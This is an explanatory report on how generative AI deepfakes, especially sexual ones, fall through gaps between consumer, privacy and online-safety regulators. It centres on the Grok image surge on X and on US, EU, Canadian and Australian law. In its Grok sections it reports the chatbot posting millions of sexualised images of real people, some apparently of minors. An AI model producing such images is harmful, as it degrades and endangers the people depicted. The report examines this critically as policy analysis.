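# Generative AI harms that no existing regulator covers

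## The harms, the regulators and what counts as a gap

Generative AI is software that produces new images, video, sound or text from a user's instructions. Some private users harm people they know by making sexual pictures of them, faking their words, copying their voices and harassing them with the results. A deepfake is an image, video or recording, made or altered by AI, that appears to show a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. A sexual deepfake shows a real person naked or in a sexual situation without their consent.

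The practice of making fake nudes with AI dates from about 2017, when Reddit users ran a face-swap model to produce them of female celebrities. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), early models took technical skill and gave patchy results, but anyone with a photo can now make a fake within minutes using a nudification tool (an app, site or model that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image). Victims now include students, with one 2026 count cited in the paper finding nearly 90 schools and 600 students affected worldwide.

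Legislatures set up most regulators to oversee companies, trade or particular kinds of online service. Each regulator has legal authority over certain people, activities and services, called its remit. Much of the harm from deepfakes comes from people who sell nothing and act for no business. Some of this harm therefore falls outside every remit, and some falls within the remit of a regulator that can do nothing for the victim. The outcome depends on how far the fake has spread and whom the law applies to at that stage.

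### From photograph to copy

A sexual deepfake starts with a source photograph, such as a holiday snap, a staff portrait or a yearbook page. The victim is the person in the photograph, and the user takes her likeness, meaning her recognisable face, body or voice. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a study of how generative AI affects investigations, uses an invented couple to show what deepfakes changed. A vengeful ex-partner used to need real intimate recordings but can now use ordinary pictures.

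In the next step, generation, the user gives the photograph to an AI system. The tool provider is whoever makes or supplies that system. This may be a company running a website with user accounts and logs, or a stranger who uploaded an altered open model long ago and has no idea who runs it. Ding and colleagues cite almost 35,000 downloadable "deepfake" variants of open models, most of them sexual.

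The user then keeps the file. There may be nobody to complain, because the victim does not know about it. An account on a generation service may hold traces of what happened, but according to *Traces of Abuse*, investigators cannot easily obtain them or even learn that they exist.

Sharing the picture involves a platform, such as a messaging app, social network or website. Anyone who then saves or reposts the picture has a copy, perhaps on another service in another country, and taking down the original does not remove those copies.

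Ding and colleagues sort the technologies behind sexual deepfakes into 11 categories, which include search engines, app stores, hosting firms and payment processors. Of the 63 US state laws on sexual deepfakes they read, only 5 explicitly target technology actors. The vast majority target individuals who made, requested or spread the images. Regulators, by contrast, usually deal with firms. A victim's chances of getting help therefore depend on whether she needs someone to act against an individual or a company.

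### The Grok images of December 2025 and January 2026

An abuser used to have to get a tool, find a photograph, generate the fake in private and post it somewhere, and each step took some effort. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe how Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, merged these steps on X (formerly Twitter), the social network that belongs to the same group. The photograph was often already on the page, and Grok answered in the same thread with a public post.

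That describes only one of the three ways of reaching Grok that the Privacy Commissioner of Canada distinguishes in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation under the country's privacy law for business.

| Route | Who runs it | Who sees the image by default |
|---|---|---|
| The @Grok account, which replies to users in threads on X | xAI | Everyone who can see the thread |
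| Grok on X, a chatbot inside the X platform | X Corp. | The user alone, unless the user shares a link |
| Standalone Grok, a separate app and website | xAI | The user alone, unless the user shares a link |

Grok could generate images from August 2024, and from about April 2025 the @Grok account could edit existing ones. An upgrade in July 2025 kept the face in an edited picture closer to the original. On 23 and 24 December xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. The button sent users to standalone Grok. By 28 December the @Grok account had posted an apology for a picture of two girls, estimated to be aged 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing.

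The surge came three days later, after Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. On 8 January X limited image generation through the @Grok account to paying subscribers. The following week it announced that the account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that by 14 January its safeguards covered all three routes. But Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that Grok was still producing sexualised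 images of people on 20 January.

Estimates of the number of images vary with who counted and what they counted. The most quoted figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, which drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of an AI classifier, it marked 12,995 (65%) as sexualised and 101 as sexualised images of likely children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the table. Scaled up, that gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 of likely children. Because the second estimate is based on 101 images, sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

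The Center's definition of "sexualised" included underwear and swimwear. The Center also did not look at users' requests, so, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, the total mixes altered photographs of real people with pictures that Grok made from text alone. The number of sexual deepfakes is therefore lower than 3 million by an unknown amount. Writers often overlook that distinction. The Canadian findings call the 3 million images "sexualized deepfakes", and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the 23,000 as a minimum and calls all of those images child sexual abuse material.

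Other estimates are of similar size. Conger and colleagues, working for the *New York Times*, ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women. They left out men, which explains part of the difference from the Center's 3 million. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) includes a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who followed the @Grok account for 24 hours and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. The *Times* estimate works out at about 8,300 an hour and the Center's at about 11,400.

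AI Forensics reported only on the images it collected, without extrapolating. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected about 20,000 images that the @Grok account generated between 25 December and 1 January, without filtering for content, and had a Google model describe each one. In 53% of them, someone appeared in minimal clothing. About 2% showed a person who looked 18 or younger, though not necessarily undressed. Bouchaud checked that subset by hand and found 30 pictures of young, sometimes very young, women or girls in minimal clothing. Only 6% of the full sample showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing someone in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%.

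Some abuse continued after the restrictions. In a sample of 50,041 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March 2026 in which Grok made an image, Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 abusive cases, about 3%. They classed nearly a quarter of the targets as private individuals, but that share is uncertain because the model they used to sort people by public role was right only 52% of the time.

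The Privacy Commissioner of Canada took no position on the precise number of images and did not need to, because the companies did not deny that the images existed. X Corp. told the commissioner's office that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada. xAI said it had no reliable way to produce a figure for standalone Grok. All the estimates above cover images that Grok posted publicly on X, and nobody outside the company has counted the images users made in private.

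### Who can act

A victim might turn to any of four kinds of public body, and each exists for a different purpose.

A consumer agency protects buyers from businesses that cheat or mislead them. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) invites reports about firms that break their promises or take people's money dishonestly. Since May 2026 it has also enforced the Take It Down Act, which requires covered platforms to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours, but the rest of its work concerns trade.

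A privacy regulator polices how organisations handle information about identifiable people. It checks whether the organisation had consent or another lawful ground, and whether it took proper care. Privacy rules can cover a deepfake even though what it depicts never happened. The Canadian privacy commissioner, for example, treated Grok's deepfakes as the personal information of the people in them.

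An online-safety regulator supervises services. Ofcom, the United Kingdom's regulator, checks whether a platform assessed and reduced the risk of illegal content and took such content down quickly, but it does not rule on individual posts. Much of its authority concerns user-to-user services, where users can encounter what others post or share.

Of the four, only police and prosecutors normally deal with individual wrongdoers. They need an offence that covers the act, an identifiable suspect, and evidence. Suspects are harder to trace than they were, because whoever made the picture may never have been in a room with the victim.

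A regulator acts for the public and usually chooses its own cases, and the person harmed supplies information at most. In a private claim, the person harmed is a party to the case. She chooses the defendant, pays the lawyer and carries the burden of proof, and if she wins, the court can award her money or order the defendant to stop. Both kinds of case may be heard in the same court. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, for misleading consumers about the safety of its AI products. Those are public actions, but three teenage victims in Tennessee had meanwhile brought a private lawsuit. Companies can bring private claims too. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used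 Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children.

### What people mean by a gap

The word "gap" covers four situations that need different cures.

In the plainest kind of gap, no body has authority over the conduct. Ofcom came close to describing one when it explained why it could not investigate the making of illegal images by standalone Grok. The Online Safety Act does not cover a standalone chatbot, where the user interacts only with the chatbot, unless it searches the web or can generate pornography, and even then Ofcom can act only on part of what it produces (Ofcom, 2026). But conduct outside one regulator's remit may fall within another's. Britain's privacy regulator opened its own investigation into X and xAI the same day, and three days later, on 6 February 2026, creating or requesting a sexual deepfake became a crime. A closer example of a gap is a man who made a sexual deepfake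 of an adult in early January and kept it, because sharing it would have been an offence but the offence of creating it was not yet in force.

More often, a regulator has authority over the company but not over the person who typed the request. Canada's privacy law for business covers organisations that handle personal information in the course of commercial activities, so the commissioner could investigate X Corp. and xAI but not their users. The companies tried to use this limit in their defence, arguing that users "bear primary responsibility" and made the images for personal and artistic purposes, so the companies had no duty to obtain anyone's consent. The commissioner answered that the companies collected the photographs and ran the tool as a business. That answer would not apply if the same user ran a free model on his own computer, because there would be no business to hold responsible.

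A regulator can also have full authority over a company but no remedy for the victim. Ofcom may fine a platform up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the money goes to the Treasury and the fine does not remove the victim's picture. Ofcom's page *Online safety super-complaints* tells individuals that the regulator cannot investigate their complaints or instruct a service to remove a particular item. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, gives a similar warning in *How we deal with reports/queries*: it can investigate systemic risks on platforms but cannot immediately take harmful content off the internet. The FTC does not resolve individual complaints either. These limits are a choice about what regulators are for, and some agencies work differently. *How We Use and Share Your Data*, a notice for people who report cross-border consumer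 problems, mentions agencies that must look into each complaint.

Finally, a body may have authority that it cannot enforce. The Canadian commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok's image tool until they could prove their safeguards worked. They declined, and the commissioner, who can only make recommendations under that law, recorded the complaint as well-founded and unresolved. In other cases, nobody can identify the maker, a company abroad ignores letters, or the regulator has too few staff. Slow investigations should be counted here with care, because they may still succeed. The case page for Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed it as open in October, nine months after it began.

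In debates about new laws, it is easy to confuse a regulator that lacks authority with one that cannot make companies obey existing law. A new statute can supply missing authority, but it does little for a regulator that cannot enforce the law it already has, which is the worry Vergnolle raises about the European Union's new ban on nudification tools.

### Four invented cases

Regulators had a lot to act on in the Grok episode because it involved a large company with paying subscribers, sexual content, and posts that anyone could see and count. Most private abuse gives them less to act on. Four hypothetical cases leave out the features that Grok's case had.

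1. A man makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague from her staff photograph and keeps it on his phone.
2. He sends it to a closed group chat.
3. A pupil makes a fake video in which a teacher appears to utter racist remarks, and posts it. Nothing in it is sexual.
4. A stranger runs a fake profile with a woman's face and a cloned copy of her voice. He earns nothing from it and asks nobody for money.

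While the picture stays on the man's phone, no platform carries it and the colleague may never learn that it exists. Whether anyone can act then depends on whether the law treats making or keeping such a picture as a wrong in itself. Once he sends it to the group, a messaging service carries it, but rules written for public posts may not cover a private chat, and only the friends he chose to send it to are in a position to report him.

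The teacher may lose their job over a video that intimate-image rules do not cover, and the person who made it may be a child. The woman whose voice was cloned was impersonated, but nothing was stolen, no nudity was involved, and she may not have a name to give the police. In all four cases the person responsible was not selling anything, which is an immediate problem for any agency that regulates trade.

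## Consumer protection agencies and the requirement of commerce

The main consumer-protection law in the United States is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The commerce requirement puts most private abuse outside the FTC's authority, but the agency can act against companies that sell the tools for it.

### Section 5, element by element

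The FTC Act lets the agency bring cases against "persons, partnerships, or corporations". Banks, common carriers and most non-profits are exempt, but individuals are not. In 2015 the FTC brought a case against an individual, Craig Brittain, who ran a website of intimate images and, according to the agency, tricked women into sending him some of them.

Brittain was also running a business, unlike a spiteful ex-partner. Congress sometimes uses "commerce" to mean little more than use of the internet. The criminal part of the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), for instance, applies to "any person, in interstate or foreign commerce", who publishes certain intimate images online, whether or not that person sells anything. But Section 5 uses the word in a law about the treatment of consumers. A lawyer could argue that a fake posted across state lines affects commerce, but the case would be hard to win against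 someone with no product and no customers.

The legal definitions of "unfair" and "deceptive" also relate to commerce. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A fake video may fool everyone who watches it but not meet this definition, because the viewers are not deciding whether to buy anything.

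A company that sells subscriptions to a nudification site is plainly in commerce, but it may not be deceptive if it openly offers to undress people in photographs. The FTC would then need to show unfairness, and the person injured is the woman in the photograph, who never visited the site or bought anything from it. The agency has sued on behalf of such people before. In 2018 it alleged that Emp Media broke the FTC Act by running a site that disclosed people's intimate images and personal details without their consent. But Emp Media published the images itself, and it is less settled whether merely supplying the tool is an unfair practice.

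A case from October 2026 shows the same distinction between sellers and other wrongdoers. The FTC sued a business that had offered help to victims of sextortion, in which someone threatens to release a person's intimate images unless the victim pays or complies. The agency alleges that the firm misled customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, and a federal court temporarily halted the firm's activities. The suit targets the firm, while the police are responsible for finding the blackmailers.

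### Trader tests in other countries

Other consumer laws word the condition differently but reach the same result for a private individual.

| Law | Conduct covered | Man who makes a fake for spite | Firm that sells a nudification tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: FTC Act, Section 5 | Unfair or deceptive practices in or affecting commerce | Outside | Inside, even if it misleads nobody, provided the FTC can show unfairness |
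| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A trader's practices directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers | Outside | Inside, mainly for conduct that distorts buyers' decisions |
| Australia: Australian Consumer Law, section 18 | Misleading or deceptive conduct in trade or commerce | Outside | Inside if it misleads |
| Canada: Competition Act, misleading-representation rules | False or misleading claims that promote a product or business interest | Outside | Inside if it misleads |

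Under the EU directive, a trader is anyone acting for purposes relating to their trade, business, craft or profession. A private person can become a trader by selling regularly, but in *Kamenova* (2018) the EU's Court of Justice held that posting eight advertisements on a resale site did not automatically make the seller one. A man who sends fakes to his friends is much less likely to qualify.

Australia's test is broader in one respect, because trade or commerce includes not-for-profit business and professional activity. The conduct itself must still be commercial. In *Concrete Constructions v Nelson* (1990), the High Court found that a foreman's misleading remark to a worker about safety on a building site was not made in trade or commerce, although the building work was. Canada's test depends on the purpose of the conduct. The Competition Act could cover a shopkeeper who fakes a video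 of a rival to win customers, but the same shopkeeper could fake a video of a former girlfriend without coming under the Act.

The laws differ more over the tool seller. The EU directive concerns consumers' economic decisions, and a woman whose photograph someone else uploads makes none. The directive does prohibit traders from giving the impression that a product is legal to sell when it is not, which could matter for tools that a separate law bans. Australian and Canadian rules on misleading conduct offer little basis for action against a nudification site that describes itself honestly. Section 5 is the most promising of the four laws for addressing the injury to the person in the picture, because the FTC can allege unfairness.

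### The impersonation rule

The FTC can also issue rules that define particular practices as unfair or deceptive. The main advantage is that a firm that breaks a rule may face civil penalties and orders to compensate consumers. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the agency has found it harder to recover victims' money for breaches of Section 5 alone.

The FTC began work on a rule against impersonation in December 2021 and published the final version on 1 March 2024. The rule prohibits people from posing, in commerce, as a government body, a business, or an official or agent of either. It does not cover the impersonation of private individuals. When it published the rule, the FTC proposed two additions with AI deepfakes in mind. One would have prohibited the impersonation of individuals. The other would have made suppliers liable if they provided goods or services while knowing, or having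 reason to know, that impersonators would use them to break the rule.

The supplier provision could have covered some makers of voice-cloning software, and it drew most of the opposition. Industry groups objected that it would require firms to police misuse of their products and discourage useful products (Federal Register, 2024). The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit, argued that the FTC had no evidence of a supplier passing on a false statement itself, which it said the law required. In December 2024 the Commission decided not to proceed with the provision "at this time".

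Covering individuals was much less contentious. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the Software & Information Industry Association, both critics of the supplier provision, supported it. Even so, the proposal on individuals appears to have stalled. The FTC held a hearing on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, and the timeline on the non-profit Truth in Advertising's page *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments* lists no later step. In September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on another change to the rule, whose title still mentioned only government and businesses. According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the agency was now concerned about platforms that profit from advertisements for impersonation scams.

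Adopting the draft rule would have done little for victims of private abuse, because it still applied only to impersonation in or affecting commerce. The Commission had said that Section 5 already prohibited deceptive impersonation of individuals and that the proposal would not change what was legal. The rule would have brought heavier penalties for a fraudster who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money, but it would not have covered someone who clones a classmate's voice to humiliate her.

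### What the Take It Down Act requires of platforms

The Take It Down Act's criminal offences, which prosecutors enforce, cover people who publish or threaten to publish intimate images. Section 3 gives the FTC authority over the platforms that carry the images, so the agency does not need to show that the person who posted an image was in business.

A covered platform is a website, online service or app that serves the public and either primarily provides a forum for user content, such as messages, images, videos, games or audio, or publishes, curates, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of its business. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) that the definition excludes broadband providers, email, and sites that mainly offer material the provider has selected, where any comments or chat are incidental. A site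 in the business of hosting non-consensual intimate images cannot use that last exclusion. The definition includes non-profits, although Section 5 usually does not cover them.

Each platform must have a removal process and explain it in plain language. The person depicted, or someone she authorises, can then send a written request, which must contain:

1. a physical or electronic signature;
2. enough information for the platform to identify and find the image;
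3. a brief statement that she believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant information that would help the platform to confirm this;
4. contact details.

She does not have to show that anyone meant to harm her, and she does not need an account. The FTC advises platforms to let people without accounts send requests easily and to give each request a tracking number.

Within 48 hours of receiving a valid request, the platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. The agency suggests hashing, which turns an image into a digital fingerprint that software can compare with other files. The duty to find copies covers only identical ones, so if an abuser generates a new fake from the same photograph, the victim may have to send another request.

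A platform that fails to reasonably comply with the Take It Down Act's removal requirements is treated as breaching an FTC rule and can face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If the FTC treated each ignored request as a violation, 100 of them would expose a platform to about $5.3 million. None of the penalty money would go to the victims. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes in *The Take It Down Act Goes Up to President Trump's Desk* (2025) that the Act gives victims no new right to sue. The FTC also tells consumers that only platforms can remove the images.

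### Enforcement since May 2026

In the week before the deadline, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to 15 large platforms, including X, Meta, TikTok, Discord and Snapchat, to remind them of their duties. On 19 May 2026 the FTC began enforcement and opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no removal process.

The FTC's warning letters to nudification sites are dated the next day, 20 May. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites* (2026) reports 12 recipients. FTC staff wrote in the letters that they had reason to believe each site was a covered platform and had failed to comply. They asked the operators to get in touch within 48 hours and stated that the letter was not a formal determination that anyone had broken the law.

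In the letters, the agency mainly faulted the operators for having no process for requesting removal. A nudification site could fix that by adding a form and honouring the requests, while continuing to make fakes. The agency also reminded the operators about Section 5, leaving open the possibility of challenging the business itself.

No FTC lawsuit or fine under Section 3 was public by early December 2026. In September the agency was still asking people to report platforms (*How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Six months is a short time for an investigation, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence about the FTC's intentions. Criminal enforcement has moved faster. The Justice Department seized websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women, TechSpot reported in June. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind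 Bars*, reported a 15-year sentence in September for a man whose crimes involved threats and both real and AI-made images.

### Which images and which services

The Act covers only intimate images, as defined in a 2022 law. Broadly, these must show uncovered genitals, a bare adult female nipple or sexually explicit conduct. Many of the images in the Grok surge showed people in swimwear or underwear, and most of those would not qualify. The 48-hour duty may not apply to a picture even if the victim finds it degrading and an online-safety regulator finds it sexualised.

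There is also some doubt about whether the removal duty in Section 3 covers AI-made images. The Act's criminal offences refer separately to "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries", meaning realistic fakes, while Section 3 mentions only the former. The Congressional Research Service explains that a court could infer that Congress left fakes out of the removal duty. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a type of intimate visual depiction, and the offences for real pictures add the word "authentic", which would be unnecessary if the basic term excluded fakes. The reading that includes fakes looks stronger, and the FTC adopts it in its guidance. Courts don't have to agree with the agency, though, and a platform facing a large penalty would have a reason to contest the point.

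It is less clear whether the removal duty applies to a tool that hosts no user posts. A site that turns a photograph into a fake nude and returns it only to the person who asked for it is hard to call a forum for users' content. The FTC would have to rely on the other condition and argue that the site makes non-consensual intimate images available in the regular course of its business. That reading is plausible, but the duty applies to an image "published on the covered platform", and a picture that only one user has seen may not count as published.

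X's removal duty covers a fake nude that the @Grok account posts on X, but it is unclear whether a removal duty covers images that a user makes privately in standalone Grok. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, in *Take It Down Act*, says that coverage seems to apply service by service, though it is unclear how broadly the FTC will interpret "service". The law firm ZwillGen warns that collaboration tools and hosting services might also be covered platforms, depending on how the FTC reads the law.

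### False requests, free speech and encryption

Critics worry that people will use the process to remove lawful material. The Act gives platforms a reason to comply with such requests, because they risk a penalty for refusing a valid one but are protected from claims if they remove a lawful picture in good faith. It also gives the person who posted the picture no appeal. US copyright law has a similar takedown process, but it lets the poster send a counter-notice and allows damages for knowingly false complaints.

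Supporters can point out that a removal request must include a signature, contact details and a good-faith statement, which give a platform some basis for rejecting a careless request. They can add that protection for mistaken removals depends on circumstances that make unlawful publication apparent, so it does not clearly cover a platform that deletes everything without looking. The narrow definition also helps, because a politician cannot properly use the Act to remove an unflattering article or a clothed caricature. The case for a short deadline is that a platform can restore a lawful post, but nobody can recall a fake nude that thousands of people have saved. That justifies quick removal, but it does not explain why Congress left out an appeal, which would not have slowed the original takedown.

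A statement on IssueVoter's *Should online platforms be required to remove nonconsensual intimate images?* argues that the Act's broad definition of a covered platform threatens private communication. The operator of an end-to-end encrypted service cannot read what its users send, so it might weaken the encryption to comply. The Act excludes email but not private messaging, and the FTC's guidance lists messaging services among those the Act may cover. The operator only has to make reasonable efforts to look for known copies, but it is still unclear how it could remove the original if it had no access to the file.

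Platforms may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Act, which protects online services from many claims over what their users post. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Take It Down Act does not expressly resolve how it interacts with Section 230, and that earlier attempts to use Section 230 as a defense against FTC claims have had mixed results.

### State attorneys general and Grok

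Every state has a consumer-protection statute, and many closely follow Section 5 of the FTC Act. State attorneys general enforce these statutes without waiting for the FTC. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026 and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter within days. The November suits by Oregon and Virginia go further by asking courts to decide whether SpaceX deceived consumers.

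By alleging this, the states avoid having to identify the users who made the images or show that standalone Grok is a covered platform. But a deception case depends on what the company told the public, so a firm that promised safeguards is easier to sue than one that promised none, even if the second firm's tool did more damage. To sue the second firm, a state must rely on a prohibition of unfair conduct or pass a law about the tools themselves, as Minnesota did. xAI has sued to block that law, which Masnick (2026), who also criticizes Grok, calls badly drafted and overbroad.

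### The four cases before a consumer agency

None of the consumer agencies discussed here has authority over a man who keeps a sexual deepfake of his colleague on his phone. The Take It Down Act's removal duty does not apply either, because nobody has published the image. If he paid a nudification site to make it, the FTC could investigate the site.

If he sends the image to a closed group chat, the colleague might have a claim on the messaging service, provided that it is a covered platform and that posting to a small group counts as publishing. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court might not treat a message to one person as publication, and a group chat falls between that and a public post. A friend in the chat could give her the details she needs for a request, but an encrypted service may be unable to act on them.

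The teacher in the fake racist video has the weakest case for a consumer agency. The video is not intimate, so the 48-hour removal duty does not apply. The FTC might investigate if the platform had advertised that it removes such fakes and routinely failed to do so, but a case about that promise would not require the platform to take down this video.

The FTC's impersonation rule does not cover the stranger with the fake profile and cloned voice, because he is impersonating an individual. The agency could investigate the company that sold him the voice software if, for example, the company had made false claims about its safeguards. If he asked the people he meets for money, he would be running a romance scam, and Section 5 would apply to him too.

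## Privacy regulators and the exemption for personal use

Consumer law is a poor fit for a woman whose photograph is put through a nudification tool, because she has not bought anything. Privacy law fits better because it protects the people the information is about, whether or not they are customers. But most privacy laws exempt individuals who handle information for personal reasons, which usually includes the man who made the fake nude image.

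### Why a false picture is personal information

A sexual deepfake shows a body that is not the victim's, in a situation that never occurred, but it can still count as information about her because the legal definitions do not require information to be true. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It also lets people demand that an organisation correct inaccurate data about them, which would make no sense if inaccurate data fell outside the definition. Australia's Privacy Act explicitly covers information or an opinion about an identifiable person "whether the information or opinion is true or not".

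In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that a camera image is personal data if it makes it possible to identify the person shown (EU Law Radar's *Case C-212/13, Ryneš* reproduces the judgment). A nudification tool keeps the face so that the result is recognisable, and the original photograph was already personal data.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada applied the same logic to Grok. Canadian law defines personal information as "information about an identifiable individual", and the commissioner reasoned that a deepfake appears to be about a specific person even if what it shows is false. The argument doesn't depend on nudity, so it would also apply to a fake video of a teacher making racist remarks. But the commissioner's investigation covered only sexualised deepfakes, because of the particular risks they carry.

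### Lindqvist, Ryneš and Buivids

The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, which includes collecting, altering, storing and sharing it. Article 2(2)(c) exempts processing by individuals in the course of a "purely personal or household activity". The UK kept this exemption in its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Without it, anyone who kept an address book would need a legal ground for doing so and would have to explain it to the people listed.

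The Court of Justice has set the limits of the exemption in three main cases. All three arose under the GDPR's predecessor, a 1995 directive, but *YouTube videos and data protection liabilities* (2019), a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, notes that the GDPR contains the same exemption.

Bodil Lindqvist helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish. At the end of 1998, she set up web pages on her home computer to give parishioners information they were likely to need, according to the CJEU press release *The Court rules for the first time* (2003). She also mentioned a colleague's injury and part-time work on medical grounds. She had no commercial motive, but the Court held that the exemption for personal use did not apply. In a passage that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, the Court limited the exemption to activities in people's private or family life, which did not include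 publishing data to "an indefinite number of people".

After vandals had repeatedly broken his windows, František Ryneš fixed a camera under the eaves of his house that also recorded the footpath and the door opposite. It caught two suspects after someone fired a catapult at a window. One of them asked the Czech privacy regulator whether the camera was lawful, and the regulator found against Ryneš. Although he had published nothing, the Court agreed that the exemption did not cover him, because a camera that records even part of a public space is directed outwards from the private setting of the person using it. The Court stressed the word "purely" and held that the exemption must be read narrowly. Woods (2014), in *Bringing data protection home*, suggested that the ruling could also apply to other recording devices that private individuals use in public.

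The third case, the CJEU's *Buivids* (2019), concerned a man who filmed police officers while he gave a statement at a Latvian police station and then posted the video on YouTube. The Latvian regulator asked him to remove it because he had not told the officers why he was recording them. He argued that he was exposing misconduct. The Court held that one recording was enough for the law to apply, and that posting it without restricting access took it outside the exemption. The Latvian court had to decide whether his sole aim was to disclose information, opinions or ideas to the public, in which case he could still rely on a separate exception for journalism.

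Together the rulings give EU privacy regulators authority over a private person who posts a deepfake publicly. That person becomes a data controller, the legal term for whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and needs a lawful ground for using the victim's likeness. For a sexual fake made without consent, it is hard to imagine one. In 2025 Spain's data protection agency used this authority to fine an individual €2,000 for spreading AI-made nude images of schoolgirls from the town of Almendralejo. It reduced the fine to €1,200 because the person admitted responsibility and paid early.

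The EU Court of Justice has not ruled on someone who makes a deepfake at home and shows it to nobody. He will probably benefit from the exemption, since he publishes nothing and monitors no public space. The best argument against him comes from *Ryneš*, which treated correspondence and address books as purely personal activity even if they "incidentally" concern other people's private lives. The victim's sexual life is not incidental to a sexual deepfake of her. But regulators have no strong reason to test that argument while they have no practical way of finding the picture.

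British regulators have also been reluctant to apply privacy law as broadly as the case law allows. In 2011 the Information Commissioner declined to act against a website on which people accused named solicitors of misconduct. He thought the exemption protected individuals who posted there, and that his office could not rule on what one person may say about another. In *Law Society v Kordowski*, a High Court judge said he could not reconcile the commissioner's view with the law.

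### Canada and Australia

Canada's federal privacy law for business, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), covers only commercial activities. It also excludes individuals who use information only for personal or domestic purposes. The federal commissioner has no authority over a man who posts a sexual deepfake of a former girlfriend, even to a million strangers, because he is not engaged in commerce.

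Australia's Privacy Act leads to the same result. Its main principles do not bind an individual who handles information in connection with personal, family or household affairs, and a separate provision exempts anything an individual does outside a business. The Act also exempts most businesses with annual turnover of A$3 million or less, which could include the operator of a small nudification site. This exemption does not cover businesses that trade in personal information, for example by disclosing it for a benefit without the person's consent, and the regulator could argue that a site that charges for fake nudes does this. In 2023 the Australian government agreed in principle to remove the small-business exemption, but Parliament's 2024 amendments left it in place.

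The United States has no general privacy regulator at the federal level. California's privacy law, the best-known state example, covers for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, not private individuals.

### The Canadian findings against X Corp. and xAI

The commissioner opened complaints against both companies on 15 January 2026 and published findings on 11 June. Jurisdiction was easy to establish. X Corp. earns money from advertising and subscriptions, and xAI sells subscriptions and charges developers for access to Grok. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users in Canada, and xAI about 1.3 million.

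X Corp. and xAI argued that users were the ones handling the victims' information. According to X Corp., the user initiated and determined any use of personal information when asking the @Grok account for a picture. Both companies added that users acted for "personal" and "artistic" purposes, words that match exclusions in PIPEDA. In effect, the companies were claiming an exemption meant for their users.

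The commissioner rejected this because the companies had developed the tool, hosted it and offered it to the public as part of a business. According to their own privacy policies, they also collected content from users, including uploaded images and information about other people. They were therefore accountable for what the tool produced, whoever typed the request. Jasmine Samra, a lawyer at the Canadian firm Gowling WLG, concludes that AI companies cannot escape privacy duties by presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries.

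The companies therefore needed consent from the people in the pictures. The commissioner held that this consent had to be express because sexual information is sensitive, people who post a holiday photograph do not expect a stranger to turn it into pornography, and people can lose their jobs or be blackmailed over the resulting images. Neither company had any process for obtaining consent.

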